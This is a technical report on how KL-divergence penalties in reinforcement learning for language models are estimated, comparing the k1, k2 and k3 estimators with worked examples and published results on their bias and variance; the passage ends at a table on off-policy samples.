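# KL-divergence estimates in reinforcement learning for language models: how they mislead and how to check them

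## What the KL penalty measures and why it has to be estimated

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in building a language model. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring rule grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers usually want the model to improve at the graded task without losing its other abilities, so they keep a frozen copy of the starting model and track how far the trained one has moved away from it. They usually measure this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Many training recipes also subtract it from the score as a penalty for drift.

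Nobody can compute the KL divergence exactly for a language model of any useful size, so training code estimates it from a sample of the model's outputs. The estimate can be too high or too low.

### The policy and its reference

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. The probability of the whole response is the product of the drawn tokens' probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call a rule for choosing actions a policy and write it π. Here the actions are tokens, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y.

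Pretraining fits the model to text that people wrote, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the policy's own responses and a numerical reward for each. The reward may come from a second network that predicts which of several texts a person would prefer, or from a program that checks a maths answer. Updates then shift probability towards the tokens of responses that scored well.

Without a restraint this process has a bad end point. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring response, or on a handful if several tie. A flawless reward would not help, because the objective still penalises any probability left on the runners-up. They call this distribution collapse. (People also say "collapse" when a run's performance breaks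 down, which is a different event and can happen without the narrowing.)

The standard remedy for language models comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues adapted earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. They started the policy as a copy of a pretrained model, kept the original frozen as the reference policy, π_ref, and penalized the policy for moving away from it. One reason for the penalty was that the reward model had learned from samples of the original model, so its scores were less trustworthy on text far from those samples. In the tasks where people had judged only style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. Finally, it acted as an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are, and it is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally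 likely.

### KL divergence in both directions

KL divergence is an average of log-ratios. From the policy to the reference it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, positive otherwise, and has no upper limit. In one experiment Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens. That means a typical response from the policy is about 3,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference (e⁸ ≈ 2,981). It sounds enormous, but spread over 24 tokens it is a factor of about 1.4 per token.

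Swapping the two distributions gives KL(π_ref‖π), a different number with different blind spots. Take a made-up vocabulary of three words and two possible trained policies, A and B:

| Next word | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| bad | 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.099999 |
| long | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| KL(π‖π_ref), nats | 0 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| KL(π_ref‖π), nats | 0 | 1.10 | 2.48 |
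| Entropy, nats | 1.03 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The reference policy produces "long" one time in five. Policy A almost never produces it, and policy B produces it a thousand times less often than A. KL(π‖π_ref) is nearly the same for A and B, because it weights each word by the policy's own probability, which is tiny for "long" in both cases. KL(π_ref‖π) more than doubles from A to B. The values in the table are exact, so a better estimator would not make KL(π‖π_ref) more sensitive to the loss of "long".

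Most writers on language models call KL(π‖π_ref) the reverse KL and KL(π_ref‖π) the forward KL, and this report does the same. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) also follow this convention in *A Comedy of Estimators*. But Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use "reverse-KL" for KL(π_ref‖π), and *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) adopts their usage. These papers can therefore seem to contradict each other when they don't, and a reader can tell which quantity a paper means only from its formula.

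### The regularised objective

Put together, the goal of training is to find the policy that maximises

E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

R(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. E is the average over prompts from the training set and responses sampled from the policy. The KL term compares the two models' distributions over whole responses to a prompt, also averaged over prompts. The coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the objective per nat of KL divergence, so β = 0 removes the penalty. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 8 nats subtracts 0.4, which is a lot if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

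Korbak and colleagues derive the best policy for this objective, as does Lambert in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by exp(R/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the reference gives two responses equal probability, and one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0, the best policy favours the rewarded response by about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero for any positive β, however high its reward.

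A small error in β can lead training to a different result, and an error in the KL term has much the same effect. If the penalty applied is twice what the formula prescribes, the run behaves as though β were twice as large.

### Why nobody computes the sum

The formula for KL sums over every possible response. Ziegler and colleagues' model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote 24-token continuations, so each prompt had 50,257²⁴, or about 10¹¹³, possible continuations. With the same vocabulary and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the count has more than 4,800 digits. Writing each response's probability as a product of token probabilities doesn't shorten the sum, because each token's distribution depends on all the tokens before it.

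For a single step with a fixed context, however, KL can be computed exactly. It is a sum of 50,257 terms, and both models produce all the numbers for it whenever they process the text. The difficulty is storing those numbers. Ziegler and colleagues trained on batches of 1,024 continuations in their style tasks, which is 24,576 token positions. Keeping the full distribution at each position takes about 1.2 billion numbers, or 4.9 gigabytes at four bytes each, for the policy and the same again for the reference. Keeping only the probability of each sampled token takes less than 100 kilobytes per model. With 1,024 responses of 1,024 tokens, the full distributions take roughly 210 gigabytes per model. Code can process the batch in slices to avoid holding everything at once, but most training code keeps only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

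Even full next-token distributions would not give the exact response-level KL. They give the exact KL at each position in the sampled responses, but the response-level KL also depends on contexts that the policy did not reach in that batch.

Reverse KL can be estimated by sampling because it is an average over the policy's own output. If we draw responses from π and compute log π(y) − log π_ref(y) for each, the mean of those differences approaches KL(π‖π_ref) as we draw more. A single sample can be far from the true value. For policy A in the table, the true KL is 0.41, but "good" gives 0.59, "bad" gives −1.11, and the rare "long" gives −5.30. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes this simple estimator as notorious for its high variance, and notes that it can be negative even though KL never is. Practitioners therefore also use two other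 formulas on the same samples. The plain difference is called k1, and the alternatives are called k2 and k3.

### What training code does with the estimate

The KL estimate can be logged for monitoring, subtracted from the reward, or included as a term in the loss that the optimiser minimises.

KL can be logged as a diagnostic even when training has no KL penalty. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert shows a run of the open model OLMo-2-7B with β = 0 in which the logged KL rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs. He considers this pattern healthy, but says a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model. The KL estimate can also be used to adjust β, in which case a biased estimate biases β too. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, so in some experiments they set a target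 KL and used a controller that raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2 per cent per update.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind most early work on human feedback, puts the KL estimate in the reward. At each token, the code subtracts β times the log-ratio, which it treats as a constant, so no gradient flows through it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, uses this penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), scores each response against others to the same prompt. It adds a k3 estimate of the KL to the loss instead and differentiates it directly. *DeepSeekMath* makes this change for convenience, because it keeps the KL out of the calculation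 of relative scores. However, Tang and Munos show that differentiating an accurate estimate of the KL does not in general give an accurate estimate of its gradient.

Both algorithms also use another policy, π_old, the snapshot that generates the responses in a batch. The trained policy moves away from this snapshot at the first update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states that π_old lags the trained policy and is not π_ref. Training is on-policy when the samples come from exactly the policy being updated, and off-policy when they come from an older or different one. The *DeepSeekMath* run made a single update after each round of sampling, so it stayed on-policy. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, so every pass after the first was slightly off-policy.

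A curve labelled "KL" may therefore show something other than drift from the starting model. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, repeats a rule of thumb that a KL above 0.01 between the sampling policy and the trained policy indicates very off-policy learning and possible instability. That threshold is for a different quantity from the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, which was the KL between policy and reference. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) applies its GRPO penalty against the sampling snapshot in its controlled experiments, which train from scratch and have no separate reference model. The reference can also change during training. In the iterative version of GRPO, the code replaces π_ref with the current policy at the start of each round, so the KL restarts from zero however far the model has drifted from its starting point.

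### Too strong, too weak, and two causes

Some people who train models find the KL penalty too strong, and others find it too weak. *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) removes the term from GRPO to avoid constraining the model's diversity and to allow more exploration. According to Lambert, the recipes for the large open models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also have no KL penalty, in GLM-5's case to speed up improvement. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, instead warns that the KL term barely regularises in GRPO's usual set-up, even with a reasonable β.

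Removing the KL penalty can hurt training. In *Target Policy Optimization*, GRPO's performance collapsed without the penalty when rewards were sparse, with error rising over training instead of falling. Lambert reports that in TMax, a recipe he co-developed for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe set β to zero.

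Either complaint can have two different causes. The first is the estimator, which may give the wrong value for the KL or have a gradient that pushes the policy somewhere the true KL would not. The second is the KL itself. Even when the estimate is accurate, KL(π‖π_ref) may be insensitive to the change that matters, as with the word that policy B had almost stopped using, which added only 0.01 nats. The KL can also be large for a harmless change, since a new phrasing that is improbable under the reference raises it whether or not the meaning has changed. A better estimator or more samples can correct an inaccurate estimate, but neither helps when the KL is insensitive to a change, which can only be detected by measuring something else.

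## Three ways to estimate KL from a sampled token, and how far each can miss

The three formulas that training code commonly uses, k1, k2 and k3, come from *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020), a note on John Schulman's website. The note is about probability distributions in general and doesn't mention language models.

All three formulas need only one number. Draw a token from the policy, look up its probability under both models, and divide the reference's by the policy's:

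r = π_ref / π.

When r is below 1, the policy gives the token more probability than the reference does. When r is above 1, it gives the token less. The three readings are

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½ (log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

and the code averages whichever one it uses over many tokens.

Such an average can miss the true KL for two reasons. The formula may be biased, meaning its long-run average differs from the true value, and more sampling won't remove that gap. The individual readings may also scatter widely. The variance measures this scatter, and its square root is the standard deviation. The average of n independent readings has a standard error of √(variance/n), so halving the standard error takes four times as many readings.

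### Where the formulas come from

k1 is the plain log-ratio of the previous section, written in terms of r, and it is unbiased because KL is by definition its average. Schulman blames its high variance on its negative readings, which he puts at half of the samples. Zhang (2025), in *Re-understanding KL Approximation from an RL-for-LLM Lens*, objects that the signs can't be the whole cause, and points to extreme log-ratios that swing the average. Zhang is right about the signs: adding 10 to every reading would make nearly all of them positive and leave the variance exactly as it was.

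k2 squares the log-ratio, so every reading is positive or zero and grows with the disagreement about that token. It is biased, but the bias is tiny when the two distributions are close. Schulman explains this through f-divergences, a family of distance measures that average some convex function f of r. Near r = 1, any two smooth members of the family with the same second derivative there are the same quadratic function to a first approximation. KL corresponds to f(r) = −log r and k2 to f(r) = ½ (log r)², and both have a second derivative of 1 at r = 1. (Strictly, the second function is convex only for r below about 2.72, but the local match doesn't depend on that.)

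k3 starts from k1 and adds a term that cancels some of its noise. The average of r over the policy's samples is Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so r − 1 averages zero. Adding any multiple of it leaves the long-run average alone, and

−log r + λ(r − 1)

is therefore unbiased for every value of λ. Statisticians call an added term of this kind a control variate. It helps because r − 1 goes up when −log r goes down. The λ that minimises the variance depends on both distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman took λ = 1, for a different reason: log r never exceeds r − 1, which means that k3 can't be negative. Nothing in that argument shows that λ = 1 gives a low variance.

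k2 and k3 are close relatives. If u = log r, then k3 = eᵘ − 1 − u, which expands to u²/2 + u³/6 + … The first term is k2. At r = 1.05 the two agree to within 2 per cent. Far from 1 they separate in opposite directions. At r = 50, k2 is 7.7 and k3 is 45, because k3 contains r itself. At r = 0.005, k2 is 14 and k3 only 4.3.

### Schulman's two tests

Schulman compared the formulas on pairs of bell curves (Gaussian distributions) of equal width, drawing ten million samples each time. In the first test the means were 0.1 standard deviations apart and the true KL was 0.005. In the second they were a full standard deviation apart and the true KL was 0.5. He gives bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL:

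| | Bias, KL 0.005 | Std. deviation, KL 0.005 | Bias, KL 0.5 | Std. deviation, KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

In the first test, reducing the standard error to 10 per cent of the true KL takes 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. In the second test, k3's advantage is much smaller, with 400 samples needed for k1 and about 290 for k3, and k2 overestimates the KL by 25 per cent.

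Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2. Later papers state k3's advantage over k1 more broadly. Shah and colleagues write that practitioners often prefer k3 to k1 because it has lower variance. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) states, without conditions, that k3 has substantially lower variance than naive estimators.

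Schulman's own test case shows why a condition is needed. For two Gaussians of equal width whose means are d standard deviations apart, k1 has a variance of d² and k3 has a variance of exp(d²) − 1 − d² (a short calculation that is not in his note). The variances are equal when the KL is about 0.63, just beyond his second test, so a third test with the means further apart would have reversed the ranking. At a KL of 2, k1 has a variance of 4 and k3 has one of about 50.

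His script samples from q and computes the "true" value as KL(p‖q), but the three formulas estimate KL(q‖p). The two directions are equal for Gaussians of equal width. Anyone who reuses the script with other distributions needs to swap the arguments in the "true" KL calculation.

### Example A: a policy that narrows

A language model's next-token distributions are not bell curves of equal width, and reinforcement learning often concentrates them on one token. In the made-up example below, which is unrelated to the three-word policies A and B of the previous section, there are four tokens. The policy has moved most of its probability to the first and left almost none on the fourth. All figures for this example and example B are calculated from the definitions, not taken from a published experiment. Means and variances are over tokens sampled from the policy.

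| Token | π_ref | π | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.588 | 0.173 | 0.143 |
| second | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3.75 | −1.322 | 0.874 | 1.428 |
| third | 0.15 | 0.019 | 7.89 | −2.066 | 2.135 | 4.829 |
| fourth | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 | −3.912 | 7.652 | 45.088 |
| **Mean** | | | 1 | 0.380 | 0.274 | 0.380 |
| **Variance** | | | 4.09 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 2.51 |

The true KL is 0.380 nats. As expected, k1 and k3 both average exactly that, while k2 averages 0.274, 28 per cent too low.

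k3 gets to the right average in an awkward way. In 90 per cent of draws it reads 0.143, well under half the true value. About once in a thousand draws it reads 45. That single rare token supplies 12 per cent of k3's mean and four-fifths of its variance, which comes to 2.51 against 0.40 for k1. The estimator with the reputation for low noise is six times as noisy here as the one it was designed to improve on.

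About 35 per cent of batches of ten draws contain only the first token. In those batches, k1 averages 0.588, k2 0.173 and k3 0.143. Each estimator gives the same reading on all ten draws, so the scatter within the batch is zero and there is no sign of a problem.

A hundred draws are not enough either. The fourth token is absent from about 90 per cent of batches of that size, and k3 averages 0.335 when it is absent. When the token appears once, k3 averages 0.78, about twice the true value. A plot of k3 over training would therefore run somewhat low most of the time, with occasional spikes that an engineer might put down to a bad batch. k3 is unbiased only if those spikes are included, so clipping or discarding them as outliers would make the estimate permanently too low. The fourth token has little effect on k1, which averages 0.384 when the token is absent and 0.341 when it appears once.

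### Example B: a policy that explores

Now take a policy that has found a use for something the reference almost never does. With two possible tokens:

| Token | π_ref | π | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| usual | 0.999 | 0.8 | 1.249 | −0.222 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| new | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 5.298 | 14.036 | 4.303 |
| **Mean** | | | 1 | 0.882 | 2.827 | 0.882 |
| **Variance** | | | 0.25 | 4.88 | 31.41 | 2.93 |

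The true KL is 0.882. k2 averages 2.83, more than three times as much, and is by far the noisiest of the three estimators. k3 is less noisy than k1 this time, at 2.93 versus 4.88.

So k2 underestimates the KL in A and overestimates it in B. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives an identity that explains how this can happen. The mean of k2 is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the KL. In A that is ½ × 0.403 + ½ × 0.144 = 0.274, and in B it is ½ × 4.88 + ½ × 0.78 = 2.83. The mean of k2 therefore depends largely on the variance of the log-ratio. When the policies are close, half that variance is almost equal to the KL. When they are further apart, it can be smaller or larger.

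The expansion of k3 shows whether k2 will underestimate or overestimate the KL. Since k3 is unbiased, the bias of k2 is the average of k2 − k3, and the sign of that difference for any token depends only on r. It is negative for tokens that are less likely under the policy than under the reference, and positive for tokens that are more likely. In example A, k2 is too low on average because the three suppressed tokens outweigh the modest rise of the first. In example B, it is too high because a single token has become 200 times as likely and the policy draws it one time in five.

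This makes k2 hard to correct. A logged value of 0.27 could come from a true KL of 0.27 or of 0.38, and no constant factor corrects both examples. In a training run, the policy can also give up alternatives at some points in a response and adopt new ones at others, so the errors may partly cancel in the batch average and then stop cancelling as the mix changes. These errors don't determine whether k2 is a good loss term, because its gradient behaves quite differently from its value.

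### Why k3's noise depends on the chi-square divergence

k3 is k1 plus (r − 1), so its variance has three parts: the variance of k1, the variance of r, and twice the covariance between k1 and r, which is negative and accounts for the cancelling. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, prove that this covariance is minus the sum of the KLs in the two directions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, note that the variance of r is the chi-square divergence,

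χ²(π_ref‖π) = Σ π_ref²/π − 1.

Put together,

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + χ²(π_ref‖π) − 2 · [ KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π) ].

k3 is quieter than k1 only when the chi-square divergence is less than twice the sum of the two KLs. In example A the chi-square is 4.09 and twice the sum is 1.98, so the correction adds more noise than it cancels. In example B the figures are 0.25 and 2.20.

Chi-square behaves differently from KL because it divides by the policy's probability without taking a logarithm. A token that is likely under the reference but very unlikely under the policy contributes π_ref²/π, which grows without limit as π shrinks. Suppose the policy's probability for the fourth token in example A drops from 0.001 to 0.0001, and the difference is added to the first token. The true KL rises only from 0.380 to 0.385. The variance of k1 falls slightly, to 0.39, while the variance of k3 rises from 2.51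 to 24.8.

*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same variance for one model answering a question and a transformed version of it. The paper writes it as exp(d₂) − 1, where d₂ is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is related to KL but gives more weight to large ratios. In the Gaussian calculation above, d₂ is the squared distance between the means, so the variance grows exponentially with that squared distance, which explains the fast deterioration there.

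Other values of λ would do better. In Amini and colleagues' general formula, the best λ is minus the covariance of k1 and the added term, divided by the variance of the added term. For example A this is 0.24, which gives a variance of 0.16, less than half that of k1 and a fifteenth of that of k3. In example B the best λ is 4.4, which removes the noise entirely, but only because the example has just two tokens. Amini and colleagues state that λ = 1 is not guaranteed even to match k1. They also mention that the best value can be estimated from a pilot sample, though the same rare tokens can distort that estimate.

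### When the tails are missing

Liu and colleagues reject the general claim that k3 is "strictly better" and give two counterexamples. One concerns support, the set of outcomes that a distribution can produce. Suppose the policy is uniform between 0 and 1 and the reference is uniform between 0 and 2. The true KL is log 2, about 0.693. But half of the reference's probability lies above 1, where the policy has none, so r averages 0.5 instead of 1, the added term r − 1 no longer averages zero, and k3 averages 0.193. This bias can occur even when the KL is finite. The k3 values don't reveal it, because r is 0.5 at every point the policy can produce, so k3 is exactly 0.193 on every sample, while k1 gives the true KL each time.

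A language model doesn't quite satisfy the conditions for this. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO* points out that a softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, so r averages exactly 1. That holds only if the sampler draws from the full distribution, and some samplers discard improbable tokens to keep the text clean. If one discards the fourth token in example A and the code keeps using the original probabilities, k3 settles at 0.335 however many tokens the run produces.

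The other counterexample is closer to what happens in training. Liu and colleagues estimate the KL from a narrow Gaussian, with standard deviation 0.2 and mean 0.1, to a standard one. The true value is 1.134. For Gaussians the variance of k3 is finite only if the sampling distribution has more than half the variance of the reference, and here it has a twenty-fifth. They ran the test four times with 10,000 samples each:

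| Run | Mean of k1 | Mean of k2 | Mean of k3 | Std. deviation of k3 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.127 | 0.874 | 0.814 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 1.134 | 0.861 | 0.682 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 1.135 | 0.869 | 0.660 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.126 | 0.876 | 0.977 | 26.7 |

k1 is within 1 per cent every time. k3 is between 14 and 42 per cent too low, even though it is unbiased in this case. Liu and colleagues put the gap down to sampling error: the readings that would bring the average up are so rare that 10,000 draws contain too few of them.

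The third run has the smallest scatter of the four and the worst estimate. The standard error calculated from its samples is 1.5/√10,000 = 0.015, but the actual error is 0.47, more than thirty times as large. With k3 on a narrowed policy, low scatter can mean that the large values haven't been sampled yet.

A softmax over a finite vocabulary gives only finite ratios, so the variance can't be infinite, but Amini and colleagues found that k3 still varied far more than k1 when they tested a language model. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model that wrote film reviews to write positive ones, then measured its KL from the original model. They sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts and calculated one ratio per whole response. With one sample per estimate, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Averaging ten samples reduced the standard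 deviations to 0.05 and 0.79.

They trace the variance to negative reviews that the fine-tuned model still occasionally produces and to which the original model assigned high probability. These reviews are the whole-response counterpart of the fourth token in example A, and prompts with a neutral or negative opening were the worst affected. The researchers attribute the low mean to numerical instability in computing the ratio. Missing rare samples would also lower the mean, as in Liu and colleagues' runs, and the published figures don't separate the two explanations. Choosing λ from 1,000 pilot samples removed the harm but gave no visible gain over k1. Their own remedy, a Rao-Blackwellised estimate that uses the full next-token distributions, reduced the standard deviation to 0.11.

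### How many tokens a reliable reading takes

k3 does well in some tests. Tang and Munos compared the three formulas on a toy problem with 100 possible outcomes, or arms. They drew the reference's scores at random from a Gaussian and added a second random Gaussian vector to get the policy's. For each sample size n, they averaged n single-sample estimates, squared the difference from the true KL, and averaged that squared error over 100 simulations. k3 had a lower error than k1 overall. k2 also beat k1 when n was small, because its variance was lower, but its error stopped falling as n grew because its bias remained.

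This agrees with the theory, as does k3's good performance. With many arms, their recipe makes the log-ratio roughly Gaussian with a KL of about 0.5, which almost reproduces Schulman's second test and is on the favourable side of the crossing point at 0.63. Their random scores also move probability in all directions, whereas a reward moves it towards a few high-scoring arms. The experiment is good evidence for k3 on policies that have drifted moderately and haven't abandoned much of the reference distribution, but it has little bearing on a policy like the one in example A.

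In example A, k2 has the smallest expected squared error of the three up to 21 tokens, and k1 has the smallest after that. Although k2 is biased, its error stays below k3's until 208 tokens.

Suppose an engineer wants a standard error of 0.02, about 5 per cent of the true KL. The number of independent draws required is the variance divided by 0.0004:

| Estimator | Variance | Tokens for a standard error of 0.02 | Settles at |
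|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.403 | 1,007 | 0.380 |
| k2 | 0.158 | 396 | 0.274 (biased) |
| k3 | 2.513 | 6,283 | 0.380 |
| k1 + 0.24(r − 1) | 0.164 | 410 | 0.380 |

Even with 6,283 tokens, the k3 estimate depends on about six appearances of the fourth token, and one appearance more or fewer shifts it by 0.007. If the policy cuts that token's probability to 0.0001, as above, k3 needs about 62,000 tokens for the same precision, while k1 needs fewer than 1,000.

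These counts assume that every draw comes from the same context. A training batch has many tokens, but each follows a different text, and the ratios within a response are not independent.

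## From single tokens to whole responses: summing, averaging and mismatched samples

Every token the policy writes becomes part of the context for the next one, so a response is a chain of draws from different distributions. The KL over whole responses still splits into single-token KLs. As Tang and Munos write it,

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | context at t) ‖ π_ref(· | context at t) ) ],

where t runs over the positions in the response, the context is the prompt plus everything before position t, and the average E is over responses that the policy itself writes. This chain rule holds because a response's probability is a product of token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios.

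Summing the per-token k1 estimates gives exactly the k1 estimate for the whole response. Summing the per-token k3 estimates gives a different number for any one response but the same expected value, because k3 is unbiased in each context. Problems arise when code averages the per-token estimates, applies k2 or k3 to the ratio of a whole response, or samples from a different policy.

### Five tokens in five hundred

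Suppose the policy writes a 500-token response, and its next-token probabilities match the reference's at 495 positions. At each of the other five, the policy gives almost all its probability to a token that the reference gives only 5 per cent, so the KL there is about log 20, or 3.0 nats. The KL sums to about 15 nats over the response, which is about 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times as probable under the policy as under the reference. Averaged over all 500 tokens, the KL is only about 0.03 nats per token.

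A response with 0.03 nats at every position has the same mean, but there the policy has changed its wording only slightly throughout. If one response in ten contains the five shifted tokens and the rest contain none, the batch mean is 0.003. The mean is correct but insensitive to a change concentrated in a few tokens, which the largest per-token values would show at once.

Response length also changes the mean. If the policy starts padding its answers to 2,000 tokens with text that the reference model would generate with the same probability, the mean drops from 0.03 to 0.0075 while the sum stays at 15.

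Averaging over a batch adds another choice, and a plot labeled "KL" could show any of three averages. For example, if one response has 100 tokens and a total of 15 nats, and another has 900 tokens and a total of 9 nats, the mean total per response is 12 nats. Averaging within each response first, then across the two, gives 0.08 nats per token. Pooling all 1,000 tokens gives 0.024 nats per token.

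In GRPO, averaging divides the reward term and the KL term by the same number, so it doesn't change their balance within a response, even though the reported KL is 500 times smaller. The smaller value mainly affects how people read the plot and how any controller that uses it sets β.

### k3 on a whole response

When k3 takes the ratio of a whole response as its input, r is nearly always close to zero. For a response with a log-ratio of 15 nats, r = e⁻¹⁵, about 0.0000003, and

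k3 = r − 1 + 15 ≈ 14.

So k3 is k1 − 1 for almost every response. Since r averages exactly 1 over the policy's samples, the missing 1 comes from very rare responses to which the reference gives far higher probability than the policy does. If log-ratios across responses followed a normal distribution with a mean of 15 nats, half of r's average would come from responses that turn up about once in 46 million samples, each with an r above 3 million.

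On the same samples, the k3 estimate of the KL can be at most 1 nat lower than the k1 estimate, but it can be higher by any amount. In the film-review experiment by Amini and colleagues, k3 averaged 0.48 nats less than k1. That is about half the gap expected if the samples had contained no rare responses, so missing rare responses could explain it.

k3 can underestimate the KL in the same way at each token. In the 500-token response above, k3 is about 2.05 at each shifted position instead of 3.0, so the per-token estimates add up to 10.2 instead of 15 unless the response contains one of the abandoned tokens. A typical sum of per-token estimates can therefore be further from the true KL than a typical whole-response estimate.

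Whole-response k3 is still the worse choice because of its scatter. Suppose the models differ at only five positions in a response, each an independent draw from the distributions in example A. The true KL is then 1.90 nats.

| Estimator | Long-run mean | Std. deviation | Responses for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1, summed over tokens or on the whole response | 1.90 | 1.4 | about 200 |
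| k3, summed over tokens | 1.90 | 3.5 | about 1,260 |
| k3, on the whole response | 1.90 | 58 | about 340,000 |

With ten such positions, the standard deviation of the token sum rises to 5 and that of whole-response k3 to about 3,400. The noise in a sum grows with the square root of the number of positions, but the whole-response ratio is a product of the token ratios, so its noise grows exponentially.

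k2 fails differently. On a whole response it is half the square of the total log-ratio, so it grows roughly with the square of the length. With a hundred of these positions the true KL is 38 nats, token-level k2 adds up to 27, and whole-response k2 averages about 740. That makes it useless as a reading.

### Only k2 trained stably in a diffusion model

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* compares the three formulas at the level of whole responses. A diffusion language model starts with a response of all mask symbols and fills them in over many steps, without a fixed left-to-right order. It has no ordinary next-token probabilities, so the researchers treated a whole response as one action. They replaced its log-probability with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the true log-probability and can be estimated by masking the response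 at random. Their main experiments used two such estimates per response.

They trained on small Sudoku puzzles and differentiated each KL estimate as part of the loss. With k1, the reward rose at first, then swung widely and collapsed to zero, while the KL estimate became negative. With k3, the reward stayed low, and both the estimate and the size of its gradient occasionally spiked to extreme values. Training was smooth only with k2, which also reached the highest reward.

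Part of this result should carry over to ordinary models. Differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages zero whatever kind of model produces the probabilities, and the exponential in k3 is just as dangerous for any long response that a program scores as a unit. The rare spikes are what the formula predicts. (The paper's appendix prints k3 with the ratio upside down. That version would explode on typical responses instead of rare ones, so the spikes fit the correct formula in its main text better.)

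The size of the effect is less likely to transfer to ordinary models, which compute a response's log-probability directly. Here both log-probabilities are noisy estimates. If the error in their difference is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, it multiplies the average of r by e², or 7.4, but adds only 2 to the average of k2. The researchers also divided the log-ratio by response length in the reward term to stop a similar explosion, but not in the KL term, so they didn't show how a length-normalised k3 would behave.

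Most training code for ordinary models applies k3 token by token, and the paper's token-level result is much less dramatic. Replacing k3 with k2 in d1, an earlier token-level method, changed Sudoku accuracy from 26.7 to 26.3 per cent at a response length of 128 tokens, from 24.1 to 23.1 per cent at 256, and from 15.9 to 18.8 per cent at 512. Both versions had largely failed to learn the task, so this is weak evidence that the estimators are equivalent, but it gives no reason to expect that swapping them would rescue a failing run.

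### When the samples come from another policy

All the averages so far assume that the tokens come from the policy whose probabilities go into the formula. PyTorch's documentation for the TorchRL function *k3_kl_token_estimate* warns that if the tokens come from any other source, the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

In a two-token example, the reference gives each token a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, so the true KL is 0.193 nats. The code scores every sample with these probabilities, and only the source of the samples changes.

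| Source of the samples | Probability of first token | Mean k1 | Mean k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.80 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Snapshot from before several updates on this batch | 0.70 | 0.054 | 0.242 |
| Stale rollout, from when the policy equalled the reference | 0.50 | −0.223 | 0.339 |
| Stale rollout, from a policy that had drifted further | 0.90 | 0.331 | 0.144 |
| Current policy at temperature 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.388 | 0.124 |
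| Current policy with top-p at 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.470 | 0.095 |
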